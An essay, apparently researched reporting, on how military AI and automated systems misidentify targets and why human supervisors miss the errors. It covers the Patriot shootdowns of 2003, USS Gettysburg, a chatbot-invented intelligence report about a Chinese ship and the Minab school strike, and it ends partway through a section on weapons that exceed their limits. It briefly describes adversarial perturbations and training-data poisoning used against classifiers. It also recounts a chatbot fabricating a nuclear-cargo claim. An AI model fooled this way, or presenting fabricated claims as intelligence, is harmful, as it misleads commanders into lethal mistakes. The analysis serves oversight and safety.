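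Operators can do little about this brittleness in the field. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that it is a design problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system. For example, a drone crew can learn to distrust the software at dusk only if someone has told them that its training images were taken at noon.

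### Errors that an enemy causes

An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose. Inflatable tanks and painted ships long predate AI, and they still work against cameras. Machine learning systems are also vulnerable to newer attacks. One is the adversarial perturbation, a change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that an attacker has calculated to produce a wrong label. Attackers can also tamper with the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's catalogue of risks for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists these among "integrity attacks" and separates them from accidental failures because defending against them is a different task.

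Calculated perturbations are difficult to use in a war because the attacker usually needs to know something about the software, and the change has to keep working despite distance, weather and movement. Shaya's results suggest that if a network relies on the background, an enemy may be able to confuse it more easily by parking vehicles somewhere unusual. Nobody tested that as a deception, but it would require no knowledge of the software.

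### When a language model describes the scene

Some military software now turns images and sensor data into sentences. In the earlier example, a program of this kind produced the false report that led an officer to strike a foreign ship. Such programs can misidentify what is in the data, and they can also make errors when describing it.

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models see. They collected 2,876 questions about images that ordinary people find easy, such as how many eggs a set of trays can hold, and kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly. They put each question three times to eight models that can read both images and text, and counted it as solved if any of a model's three answers was right. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions. It solved 83.4% of those that involved telling similar things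 apart but only 27.5% of those that involved counting, and no other model did better on counting.

The scores overstate how often these models fail in general, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. The scoring also makes the models look more useful to a headquarters than they are. If a harbour holds eight ships and an intelligence officer who asks three times how many there are gets the answers six, eight and nine, one answer is right, but the officer has no way of knowing which.

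Using a language model to write the summary adds a separate problem. The model produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow, and a wrong sentence can be just as fluent as a correct one. Unlike a weapon's classifier, which can at worst choose the wrong label from its list, a language model can describe an event that never took place. Suppose it summarizes the drone's log entry "possible muzzle flash, low confidence" as "the warship opened fire". The summary omits the uncertainty that should have stopped the officer. Puscas includes language models in intelligence work among the ways AI could lead states to miscalculate.

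### Why an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms

Even a system that rarely errs can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and a system detects 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

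In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *h* the share of tracks that are hostile, the share of alarms that are real is *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)). The result depends heavily on *h*, which the designers of the system do not control. War raises it:

| Hostile share of tracks | Real alarms per 100,000 tracks | False alarms per 100,000 tracks | Share of alarms that are real |
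|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

Alarms from the same software are quite trustworthy during a large attack but nearly useless for deciding when to fire on a quiet border, where hostile tracks are rare. A crew that learned to trust the alarms in wartime could therefore be badly wrong to trust them in a tense peace, when a mistaken shot might start a war.

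War does not make friendly pilots much safer, however, because the number of false alarms falls only from 999 to 900 when the share of hostile tracks rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The table also keeps the error rates constant, but fighting tends to raise them through jamming, damaged equipment and crowded skies. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 10% while one track in ten was hostile, the share of alarms that were real would drop from 92% to 52%.

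### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented misreadings come from air-defence systems that follow programmed rules rather than learning from examples. These cases are still good evidence about AI, because a neural network would be part of the same chain of sensors, tracks, databases and hurried people.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s,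 considered that mode reasonable for Safeguard but too brittle for the Patriot, which monitors lower airspace full of aircraft.

Late on 22 March, by British military time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen.

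The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found failures at almost every step between sensor and shot:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, so they were very broad. A Tornado on its way down to land met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.
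- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know they were silent.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
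- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry calls the battery's isolation "autonomous" operation, meaning that it worked without its headquarters, but by its account people made the decision to fire. US Central Command more narrowly blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both accounts can be true, but the British one is more useful to a designer, because transponders will sometimes fail and a system that needs every one of them to work will eventually fire on a friendly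 aircraft. McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) applies the same principle to the case, examining how the parts of the system interacted rather than looking for a single failed part.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile was fired, so they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A launcher could not fire until someone made it ready. This precaution failed on 2 April, when a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

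Published accounts of this case differ. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same error and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report reinforced the others, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. In Hawley's account, interference had created a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that was not there and found the F/A-18 instead.

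In both Central Command's account and Hawley's, the trouble began with a missile that did not exist. According to Central Command, people ordered the shot because they believed false information. According to Hawley, nobody meant to fire at that moment, and the officer had either forgotten the operating mode or never known it.

The agreement between the two batteries deserved less trust than it got, because a second alarm adds strong evidence only if its errors are independent of the first's. In the example with one hostile track in 1,000, suppose operators add a second sensor with the same error rates and act only when both raise the alarm. If the sensors' errors were independent, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 9% to 91%. If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the share would be only about 16%. Two batteries of the same type, running similar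 software and linked to the same command centre, are unlikely to make independent errors.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in the whole campaign, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. At that ratio, only about 2% of alarms from the imaginary system with 99% detection and 1% false alarms would be correct.

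The real Patriot did far better than that, but still not well enough. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 0.005%. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. The board explained that 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could be expected. It also found that IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that US air-defence systems shared and matched their tracks much less well than people assumed. It recommended giving Patriot operators more control through changes to software, displays and training.

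### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

More than 20 years later, a much more expensive air-defence system made a similar mistake. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

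People ordered these shots. The cruiser's captain decided to engage, believing the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. Faulty equipment and human mistakes both contributed to this false belief.

The Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown in December 2025. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, and sometimes displayed old data or failed to match its replies to the right tracks. The ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed for about three hours that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy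 F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and that the radar plane overhead was having radar problems.

Several independent ways of recognising a friendly jet had therefore become unreliable at the same time. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had just taken over in the ship's combat centre, unaware of the IFF fault, and the returning jets appeared on its screens as unknown contacts. Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

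That last mistake raised the odds of a misidentification more than any broken sensor did. The Houthis had answered an American strike that night with drones and missiles, so hostile tracks were common, but friendly tracks are also common near a carrier that is recovering its aircraft. A crew that believes every friendly aircraft has landed will assume that nearly all unknown tracks are hostile, so almost any contact coming towards the ship will look like a missile.

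People elsewhere in the carrier group had evidence of the mistake. At about the time of the shots, the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had identified as a missile, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us". The group's battle watch captain did not order a hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes human failings: too little training together, too little cohesion across the group, and too few challenges to the captain from the cruiser's crew. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The summary does not mention the equipment,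 but Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and also affected other ships. By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the cruiser and many other American warships use.

The published findings describe failed links, faulty code and poor decisions, but no neural network that chose the wrong label, so it would be wrong to call this an AI accident. A better classifier might have saved the jet if it could recognise an F/A-18 from its radar echo alone, but one that relied on the ship's IFF and data link would have started from the same bad information as the crew.

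### Could machines do better than frightened soldiers?

The Gettysburg case also supports the opposite argument. The crew, under attack and short of time, held on to a wrong belief despite several signs that the jets were friendly. A machine does not get tired or fear for its life, and an unmanned one can risk waiting a few seconds longer before it fires. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that fighting robots could reduce civilian casualties, partly for this reason. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites Arkin and accepts that autonomous systems may well outperform people in normal operating conditions.

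People also make serious errors on their own. On the second day of the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake, though all six crew members survived. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Later reports, described in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, one person misidentified three friendly jets in a single encounter. Machines have also succeeded, as they did against the nine ballistic missiles of 2003, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step of the engagement themselves.

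Good software may well, then, make fewer identification errors than soldiers do over a whole war, but its errors can happen all at once. Suppose 100 soldiers and 100 identical drones each watch one fishing boat every evening, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a warship and attacking. Both groups will attack an average of one boat per evening. If the soldiers err independently, the chance that they attack ten or more boats on the same evening is less than one in a million. But the drones all run the same software. If it fails only in a certain kind of light, which covers the whole coast on one evening in 100, the drones will attack all 100 boats that evening and none on the other 99. A neighbouring country might believe that one sunken boat was an accident, but 100 would look like a deliberate attack.

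Scharre warns that a failure in one autonomous weapon may repeat in every other weapon of its type. Drones in a real fleet would share some errors but not all, since they see their targets from different angles and distances. Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either. The crews of two Patriot batteries, for example, talked each other into the same mistake. But copies of a program can fail in the same second, which is unusual for people who share no radio link or training manual.

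An enemy makes the average even less informative, because a test score weights each condition by how often it appears in the test. Suppose a system scores 99% because it fails only on one type of camouflage, which appears in 1% of the test images. An enemy who finds out will put that camouflage on everything, and the system's accuracy against that enemy could then be close to zero with no change to the software. An enemy can also provoke errors against third parties. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had flown F-5 jets into Kuwait and confused the defenders into shooting down the F-15Es. The men's faces were obscured and Iran had good reason to boast, so the claim is weak evidence about what happened, but it is better evidence that Iran sees the value of such confusion.

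Soldiers fall for tricks too, but once engineers understand a trick, they can send a correction to every drone at once, which is faster than retraining an army. Until then, the trick works on every drone. Whether machines do better than soldiers depends on how quickly their owners notice the errors, and they will notice slowly on a border where crises are rare. A fair comparison would show soldiers and software the same tracks, have someone try to deceive both, and report the results under the worst conditions alongside the average.

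## Why do human supervisors miss the machine's errors?

Armed forces rely heavily on people to notice a misreading before anyone acts on it. In the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado and on the Gettysburg, people looked at a false picture, believed it and fired. Supervisors miss errors partly because of how people treat advice from machines and partly because of how armed forces organise checks on it.

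### Trust, time and lost evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice. A drone operator might approve an attack because the software has labelled a boat a warship, though fishing nets are visible on the camera. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. The paper cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although, by the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

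Deferring to a machine can be sensible. Suppose the drone's software labels 99% of boats correctly and its operator, working alone, gets 90% right. An operator who accepts every label will make far fewer mistakes than one who ignores the software. But that operator also lets through every error the software makes, so the approval step delays the decision without making it safer. To catch those errors, the operator has to disagree with the software in the 1% of cases it gets wrong, and that usually takes evidence the software lacked or misused.

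Those cases get harder to catch as the software improves. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system errs once in 200 recommendations and an officer reviews 50 per shift, the officer meets an error about once every four shifts. On most shifts careful checking turns up nothing, so it is easy to stop doing it.

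Some supervisors have no real chance to check, like the Patriot crew, which had only one minute. Decision-support systems do routine work faster, which should ease this pressure, but a commander can use the saved time to take on more targets instead of reviewing each one more closely. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. A smaller staff is cheaper and quicker, but it has fewer people who might know that a building on the target list has changed hands.

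The effect of volume is easy to underestimate. If a headquarters reviews *N* targets a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, it will approve *Ne*(1 − *c*) wrong targets. The following figures are invented, but they show how a better machine can lead to more wrong attacks:

| | Slow targeting | Fast targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reviewed per day | 100 | 1,000 |
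| Share that are wrong | 2% | 1% |
| Share of wrong targets that reviewers catch | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong targets approved per day | 0.2 | 5 |

The new software halves the error rate, but the headquarters now approves five wrong targets a day, 25 times as many as before. Even if hurried reviewers still caught 90% of the errors, the headquarters would approve one wrong target a day, five times as many as before.

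Outsiders cannot easily establish how much checking happens in a real war. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that, early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports that officers had only seconds per target were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, better-rested or more sceptical officers would have changed little, because commanders had set the tolerance for error as policy.

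Supervisors can also lose access to the original evidence. An intercepted message becomes a line in a summary, then an entry in a database, then an icon on a map, and at each step somebody leaves out a caveat or a date. In the earlier example, a language model turned "possible muzzle flash, low confidence" into a statement that a warship had opened fire. An officer who receives only the final sentence can judge whether it sounds plausible but cannot check it against the original evidence.

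### The aircraft experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on who defers to a machine and when. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

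Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using a short guide to its features. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten harder rounds followed, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After a participant answered, a supposed team member usually offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it.

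Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Their reliance on the AI depended on their background with the technology, which the experimenters measured by asking how much people had heard about AI, testing their knowledge with two quiz questions, and asking about programming and the use of AI products. They then combined the answers into an index. Their statistical model gave these chances that a person would switch after advice from the AI:

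| Background with AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew almost nothing about AI were somewhat wary of it, people with a little background relied on it most, and people with the most background relied on it less. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In an army, the group to worry about would be operators who have taken a short course on a system and used it a few times.

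The rise at the low end is better supported than the fall at the high end, because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The combined curve, calculated from the published coefficients, falls to 16% only at a perfect score of 1. Nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. So the best-informed people in the sample probably relied on the AI about as much as the least informed.

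Switching is also not necessarily a mistake. The advice was right about half the time, and the average participant had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse by taking such advice. People who were better at the task relied on the AI less. Those with a perfect practice score switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

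Horowitz and Kahn also report a smaller result for people who had done badly in practice. About half of the switches made by those with the least AI background improved their answers, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that background knowledge helped people choose when to follow the machine, which matters more for judging automation bias than how often they followed it.

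### Cadets at West Point

The earlier experiment tested members of the public, not soldiers, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated it with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they counted only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the right answer against the guide.

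The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the AI was well tested as when it was still in testing, while this made little difference to the civilians.

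This suggests that training can help, which is encouraging for armed forces, but it does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and started out better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. The comparison adjusts for both, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military academy. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

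Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The 45% figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, which is about the total number expected for easier rounds with AI advice, so it must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

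The experiment probably understates the danger of automation bias in a headquarters. It did not test errors of omission. It also did not count participants as biased if the AI confirmed a first answer that was already wrong, though officers may find it hardest to question an AI that confirms their mistake. Participants could see the aircraft themselves, whereas an officer often sees only a conclusion. The AI was also wrong in about half the rounds, which might have made participants suspicious, while a system that is wrong once in 200 cases gives its user little reason to doubt it. However, no lives depended on the answers, and a real operator may take more care.

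### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the claim was false and had come from an AI chatbot.

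In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, published on the shipping news site gCaptain, Schuler (2026) recounts CNN's finding that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst did not catch the error and used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

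Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

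All of CNN's sources are anonymous, and some parts of the story rest on more of them than others:

| Claim | Support in CNN's report |
|---|---|
| US forces prepared to intercept the ship because of a false report made with AI | Four people familiar with the episode |
| Armed personnel were getting ready to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | More than one source |
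| The report was "entirely false", and the episode "almost started a war" | One source |

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment. Newspapers in several countries, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Ynet in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it. The claim that the United States nearly boarded a ship because of a chatbot's error is fairly well supported for a secret matter, but the claim that it came close to war is one person's judgement.

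Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. It fits the commanders less well, because they apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved. They trusted a familiar kind of document, one normally written by a trained person who has weighed the evidence. The analyst had used AI to format the findings, which removed clues that might have made a reader cautious, such as odd phrasing or a missing source. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped much if nobody told them they were reading its output.

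Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming centre at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to pass on its uncertainty. AI, she said, makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. A human analyst who invented a nuclear cargo would know it was false, but the analyst in this case could send out a false claim in good faith.

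It is also unclear from CNN's report why officials looked again. If a routine check requires someone to examine the evidence before every boarding, the safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late. But the next false report may get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to have a doubt. What CNN's sources said suggests the second explanation. According to The Maritime Executive, they said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no joint standard for catching AI mistakes. Different organisations use different systems and safety procedures.

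### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike probably killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Published death tolls look inconsistent mainly because some count only children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times estimate of 120 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of at least 123 children and puts total deaths at 150 to 175. The Iranian state broadcaster's figure of 168 civilians, in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), falls within that range.

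The school was one of about 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day in a barrage that Maven made possible, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The Decoder reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The first figure counts targets struck and the second counts targets suggested, so they may not cover the same targets. Neither figure establishes that Maven or Claude proposed the school.

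The best-documented error is in the target data. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the warning never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

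The Decoder describes that database, known as MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The problem predates the use of AI to choose targets. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Another chance to catch the error was target vetting, an optional check that US commanders can request on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was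 no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

According to Erfan, officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes too far, since AI is one of several causes listed and the Pentagon has published no such finding. Erfan describes the overreliance as using an AI targeting system for work that had once taken human analysts hours. That would be a failure to check, and it could have happened even if the software passed on an old record unchanged.

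Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir has an obvious interest in denying fault, but the published evidence does not contradict it if "fault" means a malfunction. A system can work as designed and still be badly designed, so there is a separate question of whether a targeting system should present a seven-year-old record without a warning.

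The AI may still have contributed to the mistake by making the pace possible. Someone might have asked for a new photograph of each target if there had been only a few dozen, but among 1,000 targets, an old entry for a supposed naval building would have attracted little attention. This explanation is plausible, but a planner using the same database without AI could have made the same mistake. Public evidence does not show which officers looked at the entry or for how long.

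The official inquiry could answer that, but the Pentagon has not released it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the main investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. The investigation was in its final stages by June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported the same month that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review that is standard after such a strike.

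The findings are known only through officials who spoke to reporters in September. They said US officials had known within hours that US forces were responsible, according to Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026). President Trump had publicly blamed Iran. The findings were still unpublished as of 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

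Palantir has upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target, Keating writes, citing Bloomberg. This would help when a record is visibly old, but it would not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless Maven could also search the separate tool where the analyst had left it. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Because this check uses evidence from outside the military's own files, it could catch an error that every military database repeats.

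### Is a human in the loop enough?

Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike a target and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. The attack on the school therefore had a human in the loop, as did the shots fired at the Tornado and by the Gettysburg. Human approval did not prevent these attacks, so it is not enough to stop a machine's error or an error in the data that a machine uses.

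However, people did stop the boarding of the Chinese ship, and no machine is reported to have flagged a problem. In the best-known case of human intervention, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer's missile warning in 1983. The cadets also kept their correct judgement in most of the rounds where the AI contradicted it. Even an inattentive reviewer who catches half of all errors halves the number of wrong attacks, as long as the commander does not use the reviewer's presence as a reason to test the software less or attack more targets.

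Success stories such as the ship are also weak evidence of what share of errors people catch. When officials catch an error in time, someone can tell a reporter about it, but an error they miss may look like any other strike, especially if the victims are adults in a place that outsiders cannot visit.

People were in charge in both cases, but they were better able to check the ship than the school. The ship was a single, very unusual target, and a mistake would obviously have been serious. The forces needed time to prepare, and officials had access to the intelligence behind the report. The school was one of about 1,000 entries, it looked like an ordinary military building in the files, and the warning was somewhere the people approving the strike would not see it.

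A supervisor who is to catch errors of this kind needs several things that a right of approval does not provide:

- **The original evidence, with its date and origin.** The officials who stopped the boarding found the error by going back behind the report. At Minab, the age of the image might have been enough to prompt a question.
- **A clear statement of what AI did.** A commander who knows that a chatbot identified the cargo can ask a person to read the manifest.
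- **A source that the machine did not use.** A reviewer who consults the same outdated database as the software will usually confirm its mistake, much as the second Patriot battery confirmed the first one's.
- **Knowledge of how well the system works and where it fails.** The cadets adjusted their trust when they learned how much testing an adviser had undergone. An officer can do that only if the tests took place and somebody passes on the results.
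- **Time and authority to say no.** Kahn and colleagues warn that standing orders may tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer under such orders, or one whose superiors count targets per hour, takes a risk by stopping to check.

Armed forces cannot provide all of this in every case. A crew that believes a missile is a minute away has no time to request new photographs, so the best protection is to fix the sensors and software beforehand. But a school does not move, and the United States chose the day its attack began, so its planners could have checked the building weeks earlier without delaying the strikes.

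## Why is a weapon acting outside its limits a separate hazard?

Somebody had to order the strike on the school in Minab, so several people had a chance to stop it. Nobody has that chance when the patrol drone follows a warship over the border and attacks it there. The last human decision is to launch the drone, perhaps hours earlier, and the commander who launches it has ruled out attacks on the neighbour's side. More time and a sceptical reviewer would not help, because nobody is asked to approve the target.

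### The limits that operators set

A commander who does not approve each attack has to control a weapon by restricting it in advance. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. A map can also tell a drone where it may attack. The border patrol might have five limits, and all of them can fail:

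| Limit | The commander's order | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only on the home side of the border | False navigation signals place the drone miles from its true position |
| Duration | Stop after two hours | A fault resets the drone's clock |
| Target type | Attack only foreign warships | A faulty update adds coastguard boats to the target list |
| Number of attacks | Attack once, then return | The software restarts after the attack and loses count |
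| Recall | Return when told to | Jamming blocks the order |

One cause can break several limits at once. Drones often get the time and their position from satellites, so false signals could make a drone break both the zone limit and the two-hour limit.

### What makes the limits fail

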